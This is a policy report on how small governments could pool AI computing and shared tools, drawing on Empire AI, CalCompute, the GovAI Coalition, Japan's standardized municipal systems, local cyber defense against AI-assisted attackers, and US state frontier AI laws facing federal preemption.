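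More than 300 research projects were waiting for Beta when it opened. Alpha had supported over 130 projects and 500 researchers, according to HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025).

None of this capacity is for running a government. Empire AI's *Who We Are* defines the mission as giving academic researchers the computing they need for work in the public interest. A team at Buffalo can use Beta to study flood prediction, but a clerk in a nearby village can't use it to process permits. The village, like everyone else, may eventually benefit from the research.

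The village lacks access for reasons other than a shortage of chips. In the earlier example, one H100 running a modest open-weight model could answer a day's short prompts from a town with 50 office workers in about five minutes. At that rate, Alpha's 192 chips could serve over 18,000 such towns in an eight-hour day, nearly as many as there are municipalities in the United States. If the towns gave the model whole permit files, and each request took 50 times as much computing, Alpha could still serve almost 400. Demand would be less evenly spread than these estimates assume, and each town would need a secure connection and someone to call when the service failed. But a state that can build Alpha could choose to build a much smaller system for its towns.

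### California's CalCompute

California plans to build a public computing cluster but had made little visible progress on it by the second half of 2026. SB 53, an AI law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, provides for the cluster, called CalCompute. A 14-member consortium is supposed to design it and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The report must cover CalCompute's cost, possible funding sources, governance and possible uses, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. It is therefore still undecided whether California's towns could use it for their own work.

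The consortium's members would be unpaid, and the group would dissolve after delivering its report. But the law's CalCompute provisions take effect only if the legislature appropriates money. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says the legislature had not done so by May 2026 and that the state can't form the consortium without an appropriation. If so, legislators would have to provide money before seeing the consortium's estimate of how much the project needs.

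In August 2026, California's register of agency reports (*Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*) listed the due date but no report. One private group has asked for donations on Manifund, a charitable funding site, to write the report itself and give it to the state.

California's community college system is asking the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, which it expects to cost a fraction of what commercial products do. The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal, according to KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). The same week, it announced another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT. If each system builds or buys its own AI, CalCompute will have less demand to pool.

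### The GovAI Coalition

The GovAI Coalition started when suppliers were hesitant to tell San José's staff how their AI products handled privacy and used data. Other governments had run into the same problem, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, and about 50 agencies met in the first week of November 2023.

Andrews (2026) reports in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* that the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies by April 2026. Some of these agencies are state or federal, but even if all 900 were municipalities, they would make up less than 5% of U.S. municipalities. However, a town can copy the coalition's documents without joining.

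Two of the documents deal with suppliers. In the AI FactSheet, a vendor gives technical details of its product while a government is deciding whether to buy it. The standard contract clauses set out what the vendor must agree to. The Carnegie Endowment called both documents critical to reforming how governments buy AI, in an article co-written by a member of San José's AI staff. The article was written in the month the coalition released the documents.

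Suppose a lawyer charges $5,000 to draft contract terms for AI. If 900 agencies each hired one, they would spend $4.5 million on much the same document. With a shared template, they would pay for the drafting once, and each agency could still change any terms it doesn't like.

Members also share contracts. In cooperative purchasing, one government runs a competitive bidding process and writes the contract so that others can buy on the same terms. A village can then use terms negotiated by a big city without running its own bidding. Members had submitted more than 100 such contracts by August 2025, according to slides from the GovAI Coalition. The coalition has since launched an AI Contract Hub with Pavilion, a company that helps governments find contracts they can use.

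It is much less clear that vendors have changed their terms. Some vendors fill in the fact sheets that San José publishes, but the coalition's figures count members, contracts and use cases, not how many vendors accepted the standard clauses, dropped a claim to a city's data or lowered a price. Someone could find out by comparing contracts that the same vendors signed with similar member and non-member cities before and after March 2024. The coalition's growth is good evidence that governments want help, but without that comparison it is rather weak evidence that they have gained bargaining power.

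The coalition may also lack a large buyer's bargaining power, because it buys nothing on behalf of its members and so can't threaten to take its business elsewhere. If a vendor rejects the clauses, each city has to decide alone whether to refuse the contract, and a city that badly needs the product will probably sign anyway.

San José's council voted in April 2026 to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit, with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation to pay for the change. Macasero reports in the Mercury News that board members will serve as individuals, not as formal representatives of their governments. The board therefore can't commit any city, which protects members' autonomy but also prevents it from promising a vendor 900 customers.

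### A proposal to share prompts

Governments that use the same AI model could also share prompts, which can affect decisions more than users realize. A template that asks a model to assess a street plan "as a traffic engineer" will probably produce different advice from one that asks about wheelchair access, and the staff who read the advice may never see the template.

Mushkani (2026) proposes in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* that public bodies keep their prompts in a shared collection that records who wrote each one and every later change. The collection could work in three ways. In an open collection, any registered contributor can propose a prompt. In a curated one, maintainers review each prompt and make sure that different groups and places are represented. The third adds a veto that lets designated organizations block a prompt they consider harmful,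 pending a time-limited review of what to do with it.

In a pilot in a large North American city, community groups and urban practitioners wrote 443 prompts. Mushkani gave one model 50 short descriptions of disputes over streets and public space. For each dispute, the model had to choose one of three options: favoring cars; favoring walking, transit and access; or a compromise. It chose a compromise 24% of the time with a prompt by a single author and about half the time with prompts from the shared collections.

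Twelve people from six groups, including seniors and disabled residents, then rated on a seven-point scale how acceptable the answers were for their group. The average was 4.35 for the single author's prompt, 4.92 for the curated collection and 5.48 for the collection with a veto. The groups agreed with each other most for the curated collection and somewhat less for the one with a veto.

The pilot shows that changing the prompts can change a model's advice without changing the model. It can't show which arrangement is best for a city, because it had very few raters (twelve) and a different single author might have done better or worse. Mushkani presents the results as an illustration and adds that the right amount of compromise depends on the task. For example, a resident who applies for a permit needs a yes or a no.

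Towns that share a model could put the idea to more practical use by starting from a common set of prompts and editing them to fit their own policies. This would give each town some say over a system it doesn't own. A town that never edited the prompts would adopt someone else's priorities, much as Kingsland did when it borrowed an ordinance. Whoever runs the shared server could still add their own instructions.

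### Japan's standard systems

Japan has gone much further than any American state. A 2021 law requires local governments to use software that meets national standards for 20 core tasks, including resident registration, local taxes, school enrollment, pensions and welfare. It applies to 1,788 governments: 47 prefectures and more than 1,700 cities, wards, towns and villages.

Before the law, municipalities had customized their software, so each had to pay to update its own whenever national rules changed. In *地方公共団体情報システムの標準化・ガバメントクラウドについて*, a briefing for a council on local finance, Japan's Digital Agency (2026) gives this as a main reason for standardization. The population is also shrinking, and according to a national plan from June 2025, municipalities and their suppliers no longer have the people or money to maintain so many separate systems, let alone protect them from attackers and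 earthquakes.

The law leaves municipalities some freedom. Ministries set the standards after consulting associations of governors, mayors, and town and village heads, but municipalities choose their own suppliers and may make small additions to a standard system where this helps with related work. They only have to "endeavor" to run their software on the Government Cloud, a set of commercial cloud services approved by the Digital Agency. But the agency advertises a subsidy for the cost of moving to the cloud, so a town that stays out may have to justify the expense to its council.

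Four of the approved services come from the American companies Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The fifth, from the Japanese company Sakura Internet, got conditional approval in 2023 and had until March 2026 to meet all the requirements. The arrangement may reduce a village's dependence on a local software firm, but it may also make Japan more dependent on a few foreign companies.

Japan's municipalities were supposed to finish moving their systems by the end of March 2026. Two months before the deadline, they had moved 13,283 of 34,592 systems, or 38.4%, according to the Digital Agency. The agency expected 8,956 of the rest to miss the deadline, three times as many as it had expected a year earlier. That left about 12,350 systems to move in the last two months.

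A shortage of capacity at suppliers, typically of engineers, accounted for 95% of the expected delays. Izumo, for example, planned to have all 20 tasks on standard systems by January 5, 2026. Its supplier delivered the software late, tests showed that some of the old tax data wouldn't transfer, and the city put off ten of the tasks until January 2027. Izumo could do little about this, because other municipalities needed the same kind of engineers at the same time.

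Small towns and villages were less likely to expect delays. By October 2025, all 20 of the biggest cities with special powers expected to miss the deadline for at least one system, compared with 275 of roughly 930 towns and villages. One reason may be that many of the big cities' old systems were custom-built. This difference is the best evidence here that a common system suits the smallest governments.

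### Promised savings, higher bills

The national government aimed to cut the cost of running these systems by at least 30% from its 2018 level. Costs have risen so far, and the Digital Agency estimates that annual running costs for the systems that move by March 2027 will increase from about ¥140 billion to about ¥250 billion. If costs just before the move were close to those of 2018, the target would be about ¥98 billion, and the estimated cost would be about two and a half times that.

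Municipalities had warned of this. In a survey by an association of mayors of mid-sized cities, which the Digital Agency cited in April 2025, members expected their running costs to slightly more than double on average.

Some of the increase is unrelated to standardization. Wages and prices have risen, and a weak yen makes foreign cloud services more expensive. Municipalities also get better security and more protection against disasters, which they might have had to buy anyway. But the agency says the move itself has also raised costs. Many municipalities are paying for two sets of infrastructure during the transition and for new lines to the cloud. Suppliers have often moved old software to the cloud without redesigning it to run efficiently there.

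The most revealing cause is that some towns lost some of the economies of scale they had already gained by cooperating when they joined the larger national scheme. Before the move, some neighboring municipalities shared a regional data center, and the supplier could charge each one according to its population. On the Government Cloud, each pays separately for what it uses, and the agency says that such flexible pricing has become harder.

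The central government pays the full cost of moving to the required systems, for which it has set aside ¥774 billion. It attributes about ¥40 billion of the ¥110 billion rise in running costs to lasting causes and covers this through its general grants to local governments. It treats the other ¥70 billion as temporary, pays half through a subsidy, and has increased the general grants to help with the other half. Municipalities must draw up a cost-cutting plan to qualify for the subsidy. Pooling was meant to save municipalities money, but it has made them more reliant on grants.

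Costs could still come down. The Digital Agency offered to review municipalities' bills, and 331 had signed up by the end of February 2026. It had finished only 41 reviews, in which it found possible savings averaging about 30% on cloud fees, from steps such as switching off test machines at night and taking long-term discounts. Cloud fees are just one part of the bill, and some suppliers refused to break down their charges for software maintenance, citing trade secrets. The agency admits that municipalities can't tell whether a quotation is fair and so end up accepting it. It plans to publish comparisons of what similar governments pay, which would help municipalities bargain without taking away their choices.

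The government has also relaxed some technical standards so that municipalities can choose a level that suits their size. In December 2025 the digital minister said he did not intend to change the 30% target. Eleven months later, a panel began reviewing the whole program. Officials told its first meeting that the savings effort had not produced the effect they first hoped for, according to 日本時事新聞's *自治体システム、移行後の運用経費は1.8倍 デジタル庁検討会が標準化の検証開始* (2026).

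### AI on the national platform

The 20 standard systems are ordinary record-keeping software, but the same cloud is starting to host AI. In May 2026 the national government opened Gennai, a set of more than 40 AI applications, to about 180,000 of its own staff. A month earlier, the Digital Agency had published part of the software as open source, so a city can run and alter its own version. The release doesn't include the language models or the government's document collections. A second version, planned for February 2027, would add AI agents.

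The agency acknowledges that municipalities need different applications from ministries because they handle work such as nursing care and town planning. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to connect to local governments' separate secure network, who is responsible when something breaks and who pays for each use of a model.

The Digital Agency planned to offer a second service directly to selected municipalities, as a trial from about October 2026 to September 2027. It is an AI system that answers questions in everyday language about laws, official notices and other government documents. A village clerk could ask the system instead of calling a ministry and waiting for an answer. The agency pays for development and, up to a limit, for each use. The municipality pays to prepare its data and connect its network, and must assign at least one employee to manage the system.

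In return, participants must upload their own documents, such as ordinances, council minutes, budgets and plans, and keep them up to date for use by every ministry and every other participant. Much of this material is already public, and towns would benefit from searching each other's ordinances. But ministries would also gain a single searchable collection of local policy, which could help them supervise towns as well as learn from them.

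The agency plans to encrypt the logs of officials' questions, store them in Japan, and use them only to run, improve, analyze and audit the service. The trial's policy sets these limits, and a later policy could change them. The answers may also affect local autonomy. A clerk who asks whether the town may do something will get an answer based largely on ministries' notices, and a ministry's reading of a law is not always the only one.

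Japan also pools resources at the regional level. Tokyo's metropolitan government and GovTech Tokyo, an organization that helps the capital's local governments with digital services, are developing a shared platform where employees can build AI applications for their own work, according to Jiji Press' *TOKYO REPORT* (2026).

### The price of keeping control

| | Who pays | Who decides | Who can leave | Delivered by late 2026 |
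|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empire AI | Mostly the state, with members and donors | Its board | Researchers can use other computers | Two supercomputers, for research only |
| CalCompute | The state, if the legislature agrees | A consortium would propose the rules | Nobody has joined yet | No money by May, no report by August |
| GovAI Coalition | Members' staff time, San José and donors | Each agency decides what to adopt | Any agency, at any time | Templates, shared contracts and a contract hub |
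| Japan's standard systems | The national government pays for the move and shares the running costs | Ministries, after consulting local governments | Nobody can leave the standards; the cloud is optional | 38% of systems moved by January; higher running costs |

The GovAI Coalition published its first templates only four months after its first meeting. It could move that fast, even though its members are equals, because nobody had to adopt the templates. Buying a machine together would require governments to agree on who pays, whose work goes first and who answers for a leak, and the coalition has not tried this. Japan's government could simply set a deadline, but far fewer than half of the systems had moved to the municipal cloud nearly five years after the law passed, partly because everybody had the same deadline.

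The advantage of Japan's approach is that a village with no computer specialist will get maintained software and a tested data center, and may get an AI service, without having to look for them. An American village of the same size gets the coalition's templates only if somebody there seeks them out. The loss of choice is also fairly small for the tasks Japan has standardized. Most of them carry out national laws, so towns have little reason to want different software (in Oates's terms, *V* is low). Towns would lose much more freedom under a standard system for land use or local subsidies.

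A group of towns could also buy a machine together without any help from above. The town in the earlier example paid about $20,700 a year for its own server, half of it for a tenth of a technician's time. If staff had the model work through whole permit files, the town would need the machine for about four hours a day, so five such towns could share it if they left the longer jobs for the night. Each would pay the following:

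| Arrangement | Cost per town per year |
|---|---|
| Each town has its own server | $20,700 |
| Five towns share a server, and each still needs a tenth of a technician | $12,100 |
| Five towns share a server and a tenth of a technician | $4,100 |
| Paying a company at GPT-4o's price | $19,400 |

Sharing costs less than the commercial service in either case, but the towns save far more if they can share the technician too. For short letters and emails, however, the commercial bill was only $390 a year. To match that, 53 towns would have to share one server and a tenth of a technician's time, which would leave hardly any time to support each town.

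Each town should also be free to leave, or the group will become another authority it can't refuse. But when one of *n* towns leaves, the bill for each of the others rises by 1/(*n* − 1), which is 25% in a group of five and 2% in a group of 50. Small groups will therefore be tempted to lock their members in with long contracts. Larger groups can let members go more easily, but they have more trouble reaching agreement.

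## Cyberattacks on local governments, where a lag behind the best AI matters most

A cyberattack is a contest, like a lawsuit or a negotiation, so a local government whose model was good enough in the spring can lose in the fall because its opponent has a better one. Permit review is different because it applies a fixed standard, the building code, which doesn't get harder when someone else buys a better model.

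The formula behind Epoch AI's index, which compares a model's capability *C* with a task's difficulty *D*, can illustrate the difference between a fixed task and a contest. With the slope set to 1, a town's model that is one point short of what a permit requires handles the permit correctly 27% of the time. If the model improves by four points over the next year, it will succeed 95% of the time, because *D* stays the same. In a contest, *D* is the opponent's capability. If the opponent also improves by four points, the town still wins only 27% of the time.

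Real attacks can't be reduced to one number, and much of computer security also has a fixed standard. Once a town has installed the update that closes a known flaw, no attacker can use that flaw against it, however capable their AI is. But the attacker's tools affect how soon the town has to install the update. Finding flaws that nobody has fixed yet and noticing an intruder who is trying to hide are contests between attacker and defender throughout.

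### St. Paul and Nevada

Hackers attacked the city of St. Paul, Minnesota, on July 25, 2025. When staff saw that the intruders were encrypting data, they shut down the whole city network, according to Route Fifty's *St. Paul officials still dealing with summer cyberattack’s fallout* (2025). Online payments, library systems and the wifi in city buildings stopped working. The city was offline for more than two weeks, but 911 calls were unaffected (MPR News' *St. Paul continues to grapple with ransomware attack* (2025)).

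CBS News' *Gov. Walz activates Minnesota National Guard to aid St. Paul after cyberattack* reports that the governor's office said the attack had "exceeded the city's response capacity." The governor sent the National Guard's cyber unit, which stayed for 17 days, and the FBI and two private companies also helped. By October 22, almost three months after the attack, the city had restored 75% of its systems. Some old applications, which technology staff had been asking departments to replace for years, were never restored.

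The immediate response to the St. Paul cyberattack cost $2.5 million, according to Hoodline's *Cyber Shakedown Sticks St. Paul With $2.5 Million Cleanup Tab* (2026). That figure leaves out the cost of improving the city's defenses. FOX 9's *St. Paul cyberattack* reports that the state authorized $1.2 million in disaster assistance.

In August 2025, Nevada's state government discovered a ransomware attack that had begun as early as May, when an employee mistakenly downloaded malicious software. Residents couldn't get driver's licenses, employers couldn't run background checks on new hires, and some state workers went on paid leave. Full recovery took nearly a month and cost at least $1.5 million, which insurance covered, according to AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*.

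These cases show the damage an attack can do, but they are poor evidence that a lag in AI matters. The weaknesses officials have described are ordinary. Nevada didn't notice the intruders for about three months. St. Paul had outdated software and, in the words of its chief information officer, good people but "not enough of them." St. Paul officials declined to explain how the hackers got in.

Most local governments have even fewer security staff. In a 2024 survey cited in StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), 80% of local governments that responded had fewer than five employees working on security.

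### How far open models trail in cyber abilities

Criminals can download open-weight models as easily as towns can, so a short lag helps attackers too. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a chance to fix their systems before open models catch up.

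AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need an expert, with five attempts at each. It also tested whether models could carry out an entire attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Epoch AI made their own comparisons:

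| Test | Open model | Closed model or date it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

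AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so on its tests the gap has narrowed. It regards the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results don't show how a model would do against a well-guarded city.

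A lag of a few months is a large handicap here because cyber abilities are improving so fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the best models can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as models four months behind can, and 2.8 times as long as models seven months behind can. Models released in April performed better than this trend predicted.

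A town that runs its own model on a single machine is even worse off, because models small enough for modest hardware are further behind the best AI than GLM-5.2 is. An attacker doesn't need to own a machine. AISI estimates that one full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Owning the hardware may make sense for processing child welfare files, but it is a bad way to get a model for cyber defense.

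### Who could use the restricted models

The best closed models would give a town an advantage over criminals using open ones, if the town could use them. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to a hand-picked group of technology and cybersecurity companies. Anthropic wanted to keep the model away from malicious hackers because it had found serious flaws in nearly every operating system during testing.

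The first group left out makers of industrial control systems, which are widely exposed to attack (Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026)). Towns depend on these systems to run their water plants. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that even the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps state and local governments defend themselves, had no access in late April. It got full access in June, about nine weeks after the launch, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

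Anthropic invited states and other government agencies to join a cyber defense program that same month. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) describes the program as a chance to test Mythos, but a company spokesperson quoted by Jenkins (2026) said it would use Claude models that were already generally available. The program had room for only 100 members, so even if towns had taken every place, it would have covered about 0.5% of American municipalities.

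The federal government could also cut off access to closed models. After it restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, the company suspended them. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban. They complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. An open-weight model would have kept working, so a town that relies on a closed model for defense may want an open one as a backup.

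On November 30, 2026, Anthropic opened a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to verified American public-sector security teams through an Amazon government cloud service, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Anthropic did not mention towns separately, and because security teams have to apply, a town without one can hardly do so.

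This was almost eight months after the launch of Mythos Preview, longer than any of the lags in the table. A public agency that had to wait until November could have lost most of its preparation time. It would still have had generally available models, and open models may take longer than usual to match Mythos Preview. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had made restricted release pointless. That goes too far if the best open model that month was only as good as a closed one from February. But restrictions can provide only months of extra time, which helps towns only if somebody uses it on their behalf.

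### Shared defense after the federal money ended

For more than 20 years, small governments got help from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. When one member comes under attack, MS-ISAC warns the others. The service was free because the federal government paid for much of it.

In March 2025, CISA cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, and the rest of the federal funding ended that September. The Center for Internet Security kept the service running for about $1 million a month and began charging membership fees, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026).

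Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* reports that membership fell 70%, from 18,574 organizations to 5,618, by mid-June 2026. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture." Kentucky left because it didn't think membership was worth the price. The center subsidizes only 254 of the 1,592 governments with annual budgets below $25 million.

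John Gilligan, who runs the center, says its information about threats is as good as before. He has an interest in saying so, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose attackers choose victims at random from the original members, and each current member reports an attack immediately. The first attack would produce a warning if every original member still belonged, but with 30% of them left, it takes an average of 3.3 attacks. That delay matters, but the greater loss is to the nearly 13,000 organizations that no longer get the warning.

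CISA replaced the funding with a mix of grants, free tools and direct assistance. The main grant program dates from 2021 and requires states to spend at least 80% on services for local governments (SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026)). At first, governments couldn't spend these grants on any MS-ISAC services. In July 2026 the federal emergency agency, FEMA, allowed them to buy individual services but not memberships that bundle several services (SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026)). The center now says in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that grants can pay for membership too.

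The future of the grants is uncertain. State technology officials made restoring the program their top request to Congress (Quinlan, *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities*, 2026). In November, officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew it, citing faster attacks that use AI (StateTech, *States to Congress*, 2026).

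States have taken over part of the federal role. By the fall of 2026, 16 had bought memberships covering every level of government in the state. The center says in *Standing Strong Together* that statewide deals make more than 25,000 local bodies eligible, but a village that hasn't signed up gets no warnings. Local governments now have more responsibility for their own defense and less money for it, a kind of decentralization that few of its supporters would want.

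### Cheap defense and separate systems

AI could also help defenders enough to make up for the lag. It can search code for flaws, sort alarms and check computer logs that nobody has time to read. Nevada's intruders were in the state's systems for about three months, and even a model far behind the best available might have detected them sooner by monitoring the logs.

The evidence so far comes mainly from large organizations. Anthropic reports that some organizations with early access to Mythos found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. At Booz Allen, a government contractor, one analyst used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, which the company says would have taken a bigger team several months. Both companies reported their own figures, which don't show how many flaws were fixed. Better evidence for towns may come from a pilot that the Center for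 Internet Security and OpenAI announced in September, in which state and local governments use AI to find and fix weaknesses.

Towns mostly buy their software, so they benefit when suppliers use these models on their own code. But towns still have to install the updates. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, in which an open model turned published fixes into working attacks, suggests that a town can't safely wait until the end of the month to install them. A town could let its suppliers install updates automatically, but then they could also change the software without asking.

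The other counterargument is that separate systems are less likely to all fail at once. In a hypothetical example, 100 towns each run their own system, and each has a 5% chance per year of a serious attack that takes it down. A national system serving all the towns has better staff and a 1% chance. An average of five towns go down each year with separate systems and only one with the national system, but when the national system fails, about once a century, all 100 go down together. If attacks on separate towns are independent, the chance that even 20 go down in the same year is less than one in a million.

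The two attacks fit this pattern, though two cases are too few to confirm it. The attack on Nevada's government interrupted services across the state, while the one on St. Paul affected only the city, so Minnesota's government could help. There is also some evidence that larger governments are better defended. In the research StateScoop cites, 46% of state governments met a benchmark for good security practice, compared with 35% of local ones.

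The weak point is the assumption that the towns' risks are independent. A hundred towns that buy the same permit software have the same flaws, and AI makes it easy to try an attack on all of them. Separate servers then offer much less protection than they would if each had different flaws. Towns would need different software as well, and would lose some of the savings from buying together.

Towns can share warnings and specialists without sharing a network. The National Guard unit that helped St. Paul was eight years old and had never before deployed to a cyberattack in Minnesota, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Why is the National Guard deployed for St. Paul cyberattack?* (2025). A state with hundreds of towns can justify keeping such a team, though no single town could.

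## State AI laws in the United States and federal attempts to override them

A state that can keep its own cyber team can also hire lawyers and engineers to regulate the companies that build AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind the largest developers. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to stop states from making such rules. These laws are therefore a test of whether a state's competence gives it any power when the national government objects.

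### Three laws for the largest developers

California's SB 53, which provides for CalCompute, mainly addresses catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) adds that they must report critical safety incidents and that the attorney general enforces the law.

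New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. All three laws put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her office announced that a new unit in the Department of Financial Services would assess these developers.

Of the three laws, only Illinois's requires a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also requires developers to send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, as Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains. The source for the penalties is a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

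| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework and pass an annual outside audit |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
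| Starting date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who checks | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | Outside auditors, emergency management agency and attorney general |

These laws require fairly little work from state staff. The developer writes its own framework, and the state mainly has to check whether the developer followed it. In Illinois, an auditor whom the developer has to find checks this first. States therefore don't need to hire people who can examine a frontier model, but developers have a reason to look for a lenient auditor, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework.

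The fines are small too. For a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of a public court case probably matter more.

The states' leverage comes mainly from the size of their markets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have together created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in these states and everywhere else. Wyoming could copy SB 315 word for word and enforce it equally well, but a company that disliked the law could more easily give up Wyoming's smaller market.

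California also took power away from its own cities. Late changes to SB 53 barred local governments from regulating frontier models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can't set its own rules for their frontier models. The ban is defensible because a leak of dangerous knowledge would spread beyond one city, but the federal government can make the same argument against California.

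### How Washington can override a state

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. Courts may also set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one, for instance because nobody could obey both.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state legislatures not to pass laws. To override state laws, Congress has to regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a federal right to sell a product. A carefully written act can do this, so states have little protection against a Congress determined to override them.

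An executive order is much weaker than a federal law because it instructs federal agencies and doesn't bind states. It can direct the Justice Department to challenge a state law in court, but the department still has to convince a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* makes this point by comparing the administration's approach with the Airline Deregulation Act and the Clean Air Act, both of which Congress passed.

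One ground for such a lawsuit is that a state law burdens commerce between states, but this is hard to prove. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, even though the law affected how farmers in other states raised their pigs. A state AI law therefore isn't unconstitutional just because it affects developers nationwide.

A grant condition leaves a state law valid, but the state loses the grant if it passes or enforces the law. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it ruled that Congress couldn't threaten to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money to make it expand the program. Agencies can't impose conditions that Congress hasn't authorized, but a state that needs the money may give in before a court decides.

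### From a ten-year ban to an executive order

Congress first tried the strongest method, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas backed as part of a large budget bill. The Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously in July 2025, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). Forty attorneys general from both parties had opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, although Colorado's governor supported it.

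Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating a new version by November. Congress left it out of the annual defense bill. President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025.

The White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses several of the weaker methods at once. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" ones. States on that list would lose access to the federal broadband money that remains for purposes other than building networks. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when its rules against deception override state laws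 that make models alter truthful output.

Trump also told agencies to review their other grants. Where the law allowed, they could limit those grants to states that had no conflicting AI law or that signed a binding promise not to enforce one during the grant period. If a state with a law like SB 53 lost a $50 million grant, it would have to collect the maximum fine 50 times to replace the money. States don't pass safety laws to raise money, but a governor with a tight budget would still take the possible loss into account.

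The White House's planned recommendation to Congress had to exempt some state laws from preemption, including those on child safety and on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The policy therefore poses much less risk to a state that uses AI to process permits or draft rules than to one that regulates AI companies.

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, with lawyers from offices including the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The White House later published a framework urging Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with its policy. Democratic senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz responded with a bill to repeal the order, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium* from Murphy's office.

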